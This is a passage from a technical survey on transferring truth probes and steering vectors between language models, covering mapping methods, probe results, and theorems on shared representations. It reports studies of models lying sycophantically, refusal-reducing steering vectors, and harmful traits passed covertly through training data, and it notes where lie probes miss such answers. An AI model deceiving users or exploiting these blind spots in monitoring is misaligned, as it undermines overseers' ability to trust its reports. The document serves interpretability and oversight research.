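Some kinds of feature transfer more reliably than others. To distinguish them, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the content. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" became a sentence about fostering cats, dogs and fish. They classed features that were active on every version as structural and the rest as semantic. They then compared each feature's contribution to the predictions of GPT-2 small with its contribution in GPT-2 medium after transfer.

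Structural features mostly transferred fairly well, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or hardly at all. A feature for the last comma in a list is therefore more likely to transfer adequately than a feature for a topic. A truth feature would most likely be semantic, since it should respond to what a sentence claims, so a map's overall success is only weak evidence that the truth feature transferred.

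A transferred feature can keep its original function and gain another. In both models, one such feature reduced the activity of a particular attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. In the larger model, it also increased the activity of another head, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

### Steering Gemma 9B with vectors from Gemma 2B

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) generalized the idea behind such transfers in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*. They conjectured that if two models have the same tokenizer and training data, an affine map should exist between their representations at suitable layers. They reasoned that both models represent features from one universal set, each projected into its own smaller space.

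Their main test also used Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They fitted the map on ten million tokens, then compared the 9B model steered with its own vectors and the 9B model steered with vectors from the 2B. Each of 13 tasks consisted of questions with two possible answers, such as whether the model would agree with a given statement. The measure was how strongly the model preferred one answer, and the table gives the average correlation between the two versions for some of the tasks:

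| Task | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Believing that humans aren't watching it | 0.98 |
| Narcissism | 0.97 |
| Subscribing to deontology | 0.92 |
| Accepting correction by humans | 0.81 |
| Preferring immediate reward | 0.73 |

These correlations are high, but a useless vector could also produce high correlations, because both versions are the same 9B model answering the same questions. Without any steering, their preferences would be identical and the correlation would be 1. Steering with a random vector at the same strength would show how much of the agreement comes from the transfer.

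The test on refusals is more direct. A vector that reduces refusals of harmful requests had about the same effect whether it came from the 2B or the 9B model, and it worked in both directions. Each data point is based on only 15 responses, rated by GPT-4.1.

Bello and colleagues map a steering vector v as Uv + u, where u is the shift. By the derivation above, including the shift is wrong, since even a steering vector of zero would push the model in the direction u. Their results suggest that the error did little harm, perhaps because the shift was small compared with Uv. They also mapped layer 20 of the 2B model to layer 20 of the 9B model, not to layer 33, so more than one choice of layer may work.

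As further evidence, they report that the feature directions of the two models' autoencoders are close to linearly related, with a total fitting error of 114. This is less convincing than it sounds, because if each of the 16,384 directions has length 1, as is common, the fit explains about 21 per cent of their total squared length. Fitting with 3,584 unrelated predictors would explain about 22 per cent by chance. The two autoencoders were also trained separately, so there was little reason to expect the same entry in each dictionary to stand for the same feature.

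### One adapter pair per model

Pairwise maps become inconvenient when a developer has many models. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, instead give each model a linear adapter into a common space and another out of it, along with small nonlinear networks that all the models share. They built the space from four models made by different companies, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters each, then froze it. To add a model, they train only its two adapters, on unlabelled text that the existing models have also processed.

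They trained one probe for each of nine properties in the common space, using labelled examples from the four original models. The probes averaged an AUROC of 0.966 on those models and 0.959 on OLMo 2 7B, which was added later without any labelled examples. About 10,000 matched text positions were enough to align OLMo almost perfectly. These results strongly support the weak version of the hope, in which translation saves the developer work.

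The probe for "factual" text, one of the nine, had an AUROC of 0.981 on OLMo. However, it distinguishes exam questions from opinion survey questions, not true statements from false ones. Several other probes have similarly easy tasks, such as separating toxic comments from news articles. The bias probe transferred least well, with an AUROC of 0.853 on OLMo against at least 0.956 on the original models.

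The subspace limit appears here too. OLMo's vectors have 4,096 numbers, but the common space has only 3,072. Passing OLMo's vectors through the common space and back preserved 73 per cent of their variation, compared with about 97 per cent or more for each of the other models when it joined late. Kim and colleagues think the difference in width is the likely reason. A developer who expects wider successors should therefore make the common space wider than the first models need.

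Kim and colleagues had also screened the models for compatibility. They fitted a linear map from each candidate to Llama 3.2 3B and measured how often a translated vector could be matched to its counterpart among 4,096 vectors. Every candidate scored either at least 90 per cent or at most 5 per cent, and they kept only the high scorers. Vectors therefore translate well from some models and hardly at all from others, but a developer can test a new model with little computation.

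Depth can also matter. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) reports that a linear map between Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B succeeded only at the very top of the residual stream, whereas Kim and colleagues worked halfway up. The *Ventriloquist LLMs* experiment required generating usable answers from the translated vectors, which is harder than reading a topic from them.

### From 1.7 to 235 billion parameters

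The largest jump in size is in *VERS*, a study of how to make reasoning models check their work less often. Vitenko (2026) found a direction in Qwen3 1.7B that makes the model continue with a solution when it would otherwise stop to question it. Vitenko then used affine maps to transfer this direction to Qwen3 models with 8, 30 and 235 billion parameters. The two largest are mixtures of experts, so the architecture changed as well as the size.

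On 400 mathematics questions, the direction shortened the output of the larger models by 30 to 35 per cent, about as much as in the 1.7B model. Random directions passed through the same maps made the output 3.5 to 7 per cent longer, so the maps alone can't explain the effect. In the 8B and 30B models, the transferred direction shortened the output more than a direction built by a simpler method from each model's own states.

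Vitenko had to tune the steering strength separately for each model, using questions with known answers. Steering also lowered accuracy on competition problems by 3 to 7 percentage points at every model size. It suppressed useful checks along with unnecessary ones.

Reading the larger models worked less well. Vitenko used a tool, trained on the 1.7B model, that describes a vector in words and then rebuilds it from the description. It preserved 63 per cent of the variation in the 1.7B model's own vectors, but only 33 per cent for the 8B model and 39 per cent for the 30B, whose vectors had to pass through the maps. Most of this loss came from converting the vectors to words and back, as the maps alone preserved 58 and 69 per cent.

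Vitenko also tested whether the descriptions contain anything specific to the larger model. At about 960 paragraph breaks, Vitenko gave the small and the large model the same text and measured how likely each was to start doubting next. If the tool captures information specific to each model, the differences between its descriptions of the two models' vectors should track the differences in these likelihoods. They did so only weakly, with rank correlations between 0.07 and 0.19. The descriptions were mostly about the text that both models had read.

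The tool accounts for some of the weakness, since it preserved only 30 per cent of the variation when describing the 1.7B model's own reasoning. But the result is still a reason for caution about easy successes with transferred probes. A probe can detect a property visible in the text by using the part of the representation that both models derive from the text, whereas an honest report depends on how the successor itself interprets that text.

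## Whether a truth probe works in another model

The wording of a sentence usually shows its language and topic, but seldom whether it is true. A model has to use its own knowledge to determine that, so truth is a harder test of transfer than language or topic. If a truth probe still works after being mapped into a separately trained model, and the labels can't be guessed from the wording, the two models must represent some of the same knowledge in a similar way.

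### How researchers find a truth direction

A researcher runs the model on statements labelled true or false and records one vector for each, usually the residual stream at the last token. The simplest truth direction is the mean difference,

Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀,

where μ₁ is the average vector of the true statements and μ₀ that of the false ones. It points from the false statements to the true ones, but it ignores how widely each group scatters around its average.

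The Fisher discriminant, Σ⁻¹Δμ, corrects the difference between the class means, Δμ, for scatter among statements with the same label. Σ is the within-class covariance, a table of how much each entry of the vector varies among those statements and how the entries vary together. The discriminant gives little weight to entries that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to truth.

Suppose a model's activations average (0, 0) on false statements and (3, 1) on true ones. Within each group, the first number has a standard deviation of 3, because it also depends on the topic, and the second has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the scatter follows a bell curve, a probe that uses the mean difference, (3, 1), as its weights scores a random true statement above a random false one 78 per cent of the time. The discriminant divides each difference by the variance within the groups, which gives weights of (3/9,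 1/0.25), or about (0.33, 4). A probe with those weights does so 94 per cent of the time.

The mean difference is the more natural choice for steering. Adding it, (3, 1), moves the average false statement exactly onto the average true one, and no multiple of the discriminant does this. Adding a quarter of the discriminant, about (0.08, 1), corrects the second number but hardly changes the first. Adding nine times the discriminant, (3, 36), corrects the first number but far overshoots the second.

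Real vectors have thousands of entries, often more than there are labelled statements, and Σ then has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker therefore use (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, where I is the identity matrix. A small λ keeps the correction for scatter, and a very large one gives back the mean difference.

Truth probes for language models go back to 2023. As Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) recount in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network on a model's activations and found that it could judge whether statements were true, even on subjects it had not seen in training. Marks and Tegmark then showed that a linear probe was enough for simple factual sentences. Burns and colleagues found a truth direction without labels, using pairs of contrasting statements.

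In 2024, Levinstein and Herrmann reported that probes like Azaria and Mitchell's lost roughly 20 per cent of their accuracy on sentences containing negations. Bürger and colleagues explained such failures with two directions, one that tracks truth in every sentence and another whose relation to truth reverses when the sentence is negated.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". From the fourth layer on, the probes were almost perfect on new sentences of this kind. On negated sentences, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes in layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, which means they ranked nearly every false sentence above nearly every true one. A probe that detected only whether the city and the country belong together would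 produce the same results.

The error disappeared in the middle layers. At layer 7, the direction that reverses with negation accounted for about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth, and the general direction for 10 per cent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about a third, and after that the general direction dominated. The truth of arithmetic statements could be read only later in the network. A probe transferred from too early a layer will still make the negation error in the new model, even if the map between the models is perfect.

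### Moving truth probes between Llama, Qwen and Gemma

Sadeghi and Becker transferred truth directions between instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model was trained by a different company, so the experiment resembles transfer to a new training run more closely than a test between two sizes of the same model would.

Their statements came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that can lead people and models to repeat common falsehoods. It includes 2,585 answers marked true and 3,297 marked false. The researchers gave each model a question followed by one of its answers and read the vector at the last token from a layer a little under halfway through the network. They computed the directions from half of the questions and tested them on the other half.

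They fitted an affine map for each ordered pair of models on 12,800 texts from Wikipedia, without any labels and without any TruthfulQA text. Probes and steering vectors then followed the two separate transfer rules. To judge a transferred probe, they compared its AUROC with that of the receiving model's own probe, after subtracting the 0.5 that guessing would achieve from both. These are the results for truthfulness, with the transferred AUROC worked out from the other two probe figures:

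| From → to | Own probe | Transferred probe | Share kept above chance | Share of steering effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 0.96 | 0.87 | 81% | 64% |
| Llama → Gemma | 0.97 | 0.92 | 89% | 44% |
| Qwen → Llama | 0.96 | 0.88 | 83% | 54% |
| Qwen → Gemma | 0.97 | 0.91 | 88% | 53% |
| Gemma → Llama | 0.96 | 0.92 | 91% | 62% |
| Gemma → Qwen | 0.96 | 0.91 | 89% | 69% |

Sadeghi and Becker repeated the experiment with positive and negative restaurant and shop reviews from Yelp. Across all twelve combinations of model pair and concept, the probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of their performance above chance. The steering vectors kept 44 to 93 per cent of their effect, and did worse than the probes in eleven of the twelve.

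Nine of the twelve results were inconclusive, though, by the criteria fixed in advance. A share of at least 80 per cent counted as strong transfer and one below 50 per cent as weak, and most of the steering results fell in between. Only the truth direction from Llama to Gemma clearly transferred as a probe and not as a steering vector. Two sentiment directions transferred well in both roles. The twelve results also come from only three models, so a peculiarity of one model affects many of them at once, and it is fair to call the overall pattern a tendency.

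The probes transfer impressively, but the percentages somewhat overstate how well. A transferred probe ranks a false answer above a true one 8 to 13 per cent of the time, two to three times as often as a model's own probe, which does so 3 or 4 per cent of the time. AUROC can't rise above 1, so it compresses differences near the top. Sadeghi and Becker also measured the gap between the scores of true and false answers, relative to their scatter, and the transferred probes kept 65 to 79 per cent of it. For truthfulness, the probes still kept more than the steering vectors did in every pair of models.

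The maps fitted poorly on average, reproducing 48 to 70 per cent of the variation in new Wikipedia texts but only 13 to 26 per cent for the TruthfulQA answers. The truth probes still worked, which is possible because a probe needs only one direction to be mapped accurately. They kept 80 to 93 per cent of their performance even when the map was restricted to rotations and reflections. Average fit was also misleading in the experiment with Gemma and European languages, where it was good despite a complete failure for some languages.

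These imperfect maps may account for some of the loss in steering. The effects were also modest to begin with. At a strength that barely disturbed predictions on ordinary text, Llama's own mean difference multiplied the likelihood of the true answer relative to the most likely false one by about 1.4, and Qwen's and Gemma's multiplied it by about 1.8. A change of this size does not necessarily change the model's answer.

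Probes can also work well at a depth where steering has little effect. At layer 28 of Llama's 32, the best probe still had an AUROC of 0.94, but steering along the mean difference barely changed the model's preference for true answers.

### What the labels record

The TruthfulQA labels are based on what the dataset's makers consider true, and they are the same for every model. An answer that repeats a myth is labeled false even if the model believes the myth. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether the probe follows the model's mistaken beliefs. The model also doesn't assert anything in the experiment.

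Sadeghi and Becker also ran an experiment whose labels do depend on the model. They asked each model 4,000 factual questions from the PopQA dataset, took its most likely answer and five randomly sampled ones, and marked a question as "unknown" if none of the six was correct. Probes predicted this label from the model's state before it answered. Probes transferred to another model kept 89 to 96 per cent of their above-chance performance, measured against that model's own labels.

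This is closer to what a developer needs, because a transferred probe should give different results when the new model can answer different questions. The two models in a pair agreed only moderately about which questions were unknown, with a kappa of 0.56 to 0.65 (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But a probe that detected obscure subjects would also do well in every model. Most of the "unknown" questions were ones the model declined to answer, so the probe may largely predict refusals. The informative cases are the questions that only one of the two models can answer, and Sadeghi and Becker don't report results for these alone.

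Steering towards "unknown" within a single model raised the share of uncertain wrong answers that turned into "I don't know" by 18 to 44 percentage points. For wrong answers that the model repeated consistently, the rise was only 2 to 5 points. This kind of intervention can make a model express uncertainty more often, but it has little effect on confident errors.

### How much the wording explains

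True and false answers may differ in their wording. For instance, true answers to questions about popular myths may contain "no" or "nothing" more often than false ones. A probe that learned such cues would transfer well, since both models represent the words they have just read.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a way to allow for this. The floor is the best score that a predictor can reach from simple inputs, such as the text's wording, and the ceiling is the best score possible from everything the model receives. The useful figure is the share of the distance between them that the probe covers:

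U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

In one experiment, Garg trained a small transformer to combine the results of several scientific studies and probed it for the total weight that the studies deserved. On an unfamiliar kind of data, the share of variation that the probe explained fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the new data contained less of the information, not because the representation was damaged. The ceiling on what a probe could explain also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe covered 78 per cent of the range between floor and ceiling before the change and 82 per cent after it. A developer whose old probe scores worse on a new model's inputs should check whether those inputs contain less of the information before concluding that the map is at fault.

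Garg also revisited four well-known claims about what language models represent: geography, the state of a board game, truth, and the characteristics of their users. Garg compared each against a baseline that used only the input text. Some of the claims held up, but the text largely explained others.

Sadeghi and Becker subtract 0.5 from each AUROC, which amounts to assuming that the wording predicts nothing. If a classifier that saw only the words reached, for illustration, 0.80 on TruthfulQA, the transferred truth probes would keep 46 to 74 per cent of the above-baseline performance of the receiving model's own probe, rather than 81 to 91 per cent. This baseline would be easy to measure, since it needs no language model, and without it the headline percentages are hard to interpret.

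Researchers can also lower the floor through their choice of test sentences. In the four sentences that place Paris and Lima in France and Peru, every word occurs equally often in true and false sentences, so counting words can't distinguish them. Success by a transferred probe on thousands of such sentences, with cities that were not in its training data, would be better evidence of shared knowledge than a high score on answers that differ in style.

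### One truth direction or several

A developer can transfer a model's truth direction only if the model has a single one, which Azizian and colleagues doubt. They trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct on seven sets of questions, covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. In Qwen 2.5 7B, probes trained on one general-knowledge set also worked on the others, but most other combinations did much worse than a probe trained on the set being tested. The cosine similarity between two probes was usually below 0.5.

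Training on more varied data didn't solve the problem. A probe trained on six of the sets still performed substantially worse on the seventh. The best weighted sum of the other six probes also fell short, even when the researchers chose the weights using labels from the seventh set.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that models have both general and specific truth directions. They built sets of true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four, so a probe trained on fiction, with statements like "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", also worked on facts like the boiling point of water.

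To separate the directions, they first trained a probe on all their data, removed its direction from every vector, and trained another on what remained. The first five directions found this way, all at right angles to each other, were each accurate on every kind of statement. After removing the shared directions, they could still find others that worked almost perfectly on one kind of statement and at chance on the rest.

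They also explain why probes that agree in practice can look unrelated. Cosine similarity counts every entry of the vector equally, including entries that hardly vary. Take two probes with weights (1, 10) and (1, −10), in a model where the first number has a standard deviation of 1 and the second one of 0.01. Their cosine similarity is −0.98, as if they were opposites, yet they give nearly the same scores because the second number is almost constant. Ying and colleagues weight the comparison by the covariance C of the test data:

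wᵀCv / √(wᵀCw · vᵀCv).

The weighted measure gives +0.98 for the two toy probes. Across all the pairs of datasets tested, it accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in how well a probe transferred, compared with 56 per cent for ordinary cosine similarity. It would also be the better measure for comparing a transferred probe with a freshly trained one.

The low cosines that Azizian and colleagues report are weak evidence by themselves, but their performance tests are stronger. Their findings are compatible with those of Ying and colleagues. When Azizian and colleagues trained one probe on all seven datasets, it performed nearly as well as the specialised probes, as did Ying and colleagues' joint probe. In both studies, the training data had to include the domain where the probe would be used.

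A joint probe may be little more than a sum of specialised ones. Azizian and colleagues got about the same performance as the joint probe by adding up the weights of their seven probes. Ying and colleagues consider the same possibility because their general direction didn't help with steering. In Llama 3.1 8B, most of the specific directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers over wrong ones, while the general direction slightly reduced it. If the general direction is a sum, a developer can't expect it to cover a domain that nobody included, such as hidden flaws in ten thousand lines of code, and even a perfect map to the successor model won't extend its coverage.

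### False statements and lies

A probe for truth and a probe for lying should sometimes give different answers. The table shows which statements a perfect probe of each kind would flag:

| What the model does | Contradicts the facts | Contradicts what the model represents | Lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that Paris is in France | no | no | no |
| Names a minister who resigned after its training ended | yes | no | no |
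| Says that code works, representing it correctly as broken | yes | yes | yes |
| Says that code works, representing it wrongly as broken | no | yes | yes |
| Says that Paris is in Peru because the user asked it to play a liar | yes | yes | no |

The three columns agree on easy sentences outside a game, so a probe trained on such sentences could have learned any of them. Ying and colleagues tested two situations in which the columns might differ.

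In the first, the model tells a user what the user wants to hear. The researchers recorded the model's answers to multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics. They then asked the questions again, introducing the user as, for instance, a Stanford physics professor who believed a particular answer was correct. They counted a switch to the user's answer as sycophantic lying, and compared these cases with ones where the user favoured the model's original answer and the model kept it.

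In the second, the researchers told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects a false statement, so the researchers labelled a false statement honest and a true one a lie.

Probes trained on the five ordinary kinds of statement scored only about 0.55 on both new sets. In the other direction, a probe trained on the pretending game had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, well below chance. Reversing its verdicts would raise that to about 0.72, so the probe had learned something about plain truth. It had learned it with the opposite sign because the true statements in its training data were the lies. If a developer carried this probe to a successor model and used it on ordinary claims, it would tend to flag the true ones as lies.

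The sycophantic answers may not be lies. A model given a professor's opinion may reasonably come to accept it, in which case its new answer is honest. The 70B model switched in only 8.5 per cent of cases, and less often when it was confident or its first answer was correct, which would also fit sincere deference. Ying and colleagues got similar results when they kept only confident answers or only answers that were originally correct. This makes sincere deference a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

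If sycophantic answers are lies, truth probes may be less reliable at detecting them in further-trained copies of a model. Ying and colleagues compared each chat model with the base model it was made from, training new probes for both. In the 70B base model, probes trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction scored 0.74 on sycophantic answers. They scored 0.62 in the 70B chat model and 0.59 in the 8B chat model. The extra training had apparently made the models represent sycophancy less like the other kinds of falsehood. In two Qwen models, this shift appeared only when the researchers put a stronger penalty on large probe weights, so it is less certain there.

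Tsatsos found that probes for harmful requests survive such training almost unchanged. A similar check of a truth probe on ordinary statements could be misleading. An old truth probe might still separate "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Peru" in the chat model but miss more of the false answers that the model gives to please its users. The developer wouldn't notice this unless the test set included such answers.

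### Inheritance and independent training

A copy of a model has an advantage over a new model because its parts stay in the same places. In *The Truth Stays in the Family*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) show this for attention heads. They gave a model a passage or a picture, a question, and an answer that was either faithful to the source or made up. They trained a probe on each head's output at the last token of the answer and used the probe's accuracy as the head's score.

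The language model Vicuna 7B and two models that other developers built from it by adding image input had very similar patterns of scores. Models in a Qwen 2.5 family also had patterns very similar to one another. Correlations within a family ranged from about 0.77 to 0.98. When the researchers tested Vicuna and its descendants on different datasets, the correlations were still 0.51 to 0.64, while those between Vicuna and the unrelated Mistral 7B were 0.04 to 0.08. The attention weights had barely changed within the Vicuna family. They differed by about 0.03 on average, compared with 1.01 between Vicuna and Mistral.

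Choi and colleagues conclude that truthful heads are specific to a lineage. However, they compare heads by position, and there is no reason to expect separately trained networks to have the same function in the head with the same number. Mistral may have heads just like Vicuna's at other positions. Sadeghi and Becker recovered most of a truth probe's performance between unrelated models by fitting a map between their residual streams, which suggests that separately trained models share much of how they represent truth.

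Choi and colleagues also used an ancestor's scores to choose which heads to amplify in its descendant. In one image model, this reduced the share of described objects that weren't in the picture from 7.0 to 5.4 per cent. On a test of spotting made-up answers, scores from Llama 2 raised Vicuna's accuracy from 39 to 48 per cent, which is still no better than chance. These results concern faithfulness to a supplied source. An answer can be faithful to a passage that the model represents as false, so we learn little about honesty from these heads.

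Behavioural traits can also pass from one model to the next through training data that doesn't refer to them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a "teacher" model a trait such as a preference for owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed anything that referred to the trait. Training a "student" model on the rest increased its preference for owls. Harmful tendencies passed on in the same way. The traits generally did not pass on when teacher and student came from different base models.

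They also prove a theorem about it, and a simplified version shows why the shared starting point matters. Let both models start from weights θ, and let a little training move the teacher to θ + δ. Write J for the matrix that describes how the outputs on the training texts respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. If the student takes a small step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by ηJᵀJδ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

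δ · ηJᵀJδ = η‖Jδ‖²,

which is never negative. Whatever the texts are about, imitating the teacher can't take the student in the opposite direction to the teacher's own change, and normally takes it part of the way along. A student with different starting weights has different outputs for countless other reasons, and a different J. Its step needn't have any overlap with δ.

Passing a trait from one model to another through unrelated text depends on the two models starting from the same weights, and similar representations are not enough. Suppose a developer has made one model honest and trains the next on text it wrote. If the next model is a further-trained copy of the same base, it may pick up some of the honesty even from text about unrelated subjects, but it may also pick up bad habits that nobody has noticed. If it starts from new random weights, it can still learn from what the text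 explicitly contains, but the developer shouldn't expect it to learn honesty from arithmetic exercises.

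## When theory guarantees that one model's concepts can be translated into another's

Two models can make exactly the same predictions and still explain them with different hidden variables. Suppose programmers run two tests on each of many programs. Programs fail each test half the time, and the two results agree for five programs in eight. In one model, half of all programs have a hidden flaw. A flawed program fails each test independently with probability 3/4, and a sound program with probability 1/4. Another model has no such variable. It treats the first result as a coin toss and predicts that the second will match it with probability 5/8. No number of paired results could favour one model over the other, but only the first has a variable that means "flawed".

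An experiment can show that a particular translation worked, but not that one had to exist. Huh and colleagues' derivation from co-occurrence statistics showed that a translation had to exist, but only in an idealised world. Other theorems need different assumptions.

### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to two observables, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the observables with a hidden variable, or latent. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob happens to use. The answer depends on two conditions:

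- Mediation: the latent Λ accounts for all the dependence between the observables, so P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) P(x₂ | λ).
- Redundancy: either observable alone is enough to work out the latent, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas in a closed container is an approximate example. One can estimate it accurately from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once one knows it, the exact state of one chunk gives almost no further information about the state of a distant chunk.

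The central theorem is that any mediating latent Λ determines any redundant latent Λ′. The proof starts by fixing a value of Λ, which makes X₁ and X₂ independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both equal Λ′, so they are always equal to each other. Independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so Λ′ has only one possible value once Λ is fixed.

Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents' latents mediate between X₁ and X₂. If Alice's latent is also redundant, Bob's must determine it. They also prove the converse. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially accounts for whatever the two have in common, and Alice's latent can be a function of Bob's in both cases only if it is redundant. If both agents' latents are natural, each determines the other.

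### A coin of unknown bias

Few concepts meet these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also give an approximate version. It uses conditional entropy, H(Λ′ | Λ), which is the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains once Λ is known. This is 0 bits if Λ settles the matter and 1 bit if it leaves a fair coin toss. If mediation fails by ε₁ bits and redundancy by ε₂, then for two observables

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε₁ + 2ε₂.

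In their worked example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. At the start she considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. The bias mediates between the two batches exactly, because the flips are independent once the bias is known. The majority result is nearly redundant, because the second batch almost always has the same majority as the first.

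The exception is a coin that is close to fair. A thousand flips reveal the bias to within about 0.03, so the majority is in real doubt only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half. About 6 per cent of the possible biases fall in that range, and for them the uncertainty is roughly 1 bit. The exact calculation gives an average of 0.058 bits, so by the general bound, someone who knows the bias is uncertain about the majority by at most 0.12 bits.

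A more careful argument, which Wentworth and Lorell leave as an exercise, halves this figure. The first batch alone fixes its majority, so once the bias is known, the second batch adds no information about it. Hence

H(majority | bias) = H(majority | bias, second batch) ≤ H(majority | second batch) = 0.058.

The translation works in only one direction. A model that tracks the bias also contains the concept "mostly heads", but a model that tracks only "mostly heads" can't distinguish a bias of 0.6 from one of 0.9. For a translation in both directions, both latents must be natural. The bias is natural only if it is rounded coarsely enough that one can recover it from a single batch, but finely enough that the batches are independent given the rounded value.

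The hidden flaw from the opening example mediates between the two tests but isn't redundant, because after one failed test the probability of a flaw is only 3/4, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty. The second model can therefore use the first test result as its latent, and the best translation of that result into "flawed" or "sound" is wrong for a quarter of all programs.

More evidence can fix this. If each observable is a batch of eleven tests, the majority result in either batch misjudges only about 3 per cent of programs, so the flaw is approximately natural. Wentworth and Lorell recommend this kind of grouping because their error bound gets worse as the number of separate observables grows. But grouping helps only if the flaw shows up in many places. The theorem gives no guarantee for a flaw that shows up in only one rare situation.

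The theorem also shows only that some function from one latent to the other exists. This function need not be affine or even simple, so the guarantee is not enough for a probe. As Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge, the agents would still have to find out which of their latents correspond.

### Equal outputs and linear maps

Another theorem does guarantee a linear map, but it needs much more agreement. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider models that turn an input x into a vector f(x), give each possible label y a vector g(y), and compute probabilities as

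p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all labels. Most language models have this form. The input is the text so far, the labels are the possible next tokens, and f(x) is the representation at the last layer.

The denominator cancels when one compares two tokens, a and b:

log [p(a | x) / p(b | x)] = (g(a) − g(b))·f(x).

Suppose a second model, with vectors f′ and g′, produces the same probabilities for every text. These log-odds are then the same in both models. If the vectors have M numbers, choose M pairs of tokens and write the differences g(a) − g(b) as the columns of a matrix L, and likewise L′ for the second model. Then

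Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), and so f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀf(x).

One matrix therefore translates every text's representation from the first model to the second. The remaining assumption, called the diversity condition, is that the pairs can be chosen so that both matrices have an inverse. This requires at least M + 1 tokens, and GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 is large enough.

A toy case has three possible next tokens. The old model's token vectors are (1, 0) for "sound", (0, 1) for "flawed" and (0, 0) for "unclear". A text with the vector (2, 1) has log-odds of 2 for "sound" and 1 for "flawed", each relative to "unclear". A new model with the token vectors (½, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0) must represent the same text as (4, ½) to produce the same odds. The map from the old model's text vectors to the new model's doubles the first number and halves the second.

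The theorem doesn't depend on how the earlier layers work, so the two models can have entirely different architectures. But the guarantee is less useful than it looks. In the proof, Lᵀf(x) is a list of log-odds, so the last layer's vector is those log-odds in other coordinates. Anything a linear probe can read at this layer could also be calculated from the model's next-token probabilities. If a model represents a program as broken but is about to write that it works, the last layer carries that information only to the extent that it changes the odds of some tokens, possibly very unlikely ones.

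Truth probes usually read from the middle layers, which the theorem doesn't cover. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the last layers were much more strongly correlated across models than three earlier layers were. The result fits the theory, although the four models don't meet the theorem's conditions because their widths and predictions differ. It also fits the report in *Ventriloquist LLMs* that a linear map succeeded only at the very top of the residual stream. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) extends the theory to earlier layers, including those of next-token predictors, and argues that their representations are nearly determined up to a rigid motion. The argument involves a bi-Lipschitz condition, which limits how much a function can stretch or shrink distances.

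### Nearly equal outputs

Separately trained models never produce exactly equal probabilities. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that nearly equal probabilities don't guarantee a nearly linear map between the models' representations if closeness is measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This divergence is the average log ratio between two models' probabilities, weighted by the first model's probabilities, and standard training minimises a version of it.

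Take two image classifiers that look at the same picture of a cat:

| Label | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Dog | 0.00099 | 0.00001 |
| Spaceship | 0.00001 | 0.00099 |

With natural logarithms, the KL divergence is only 0.0045, because the models differ only on labels to which both assign very low probability. Yet one model makes "dog" 99 times as likely as "spaceship", and the other does the reverse. The last layer's geometry depends on these odds just as much as on the odds of "cat".

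Nielsen and colleagues turn this into a general construction. They give all the labels vectors of length ρ and place each input closest in angle to its correct label. For the second model, they shuffle the labels' positions and move each cluster of inputs along with its label. Both models still favour the correct label, but different labels are now neighbours. As ρ grows, nearly all the probability goes to the correct label in both models, so the KL divergence shrinks while the inputs' vectors stay where they are:

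| Length of label vectors, ρ | KL divergence | Correlation after the best linear alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that a linear map fits perfectly. The construction shows that such pairs of models exist, but not that training tends to produce them.

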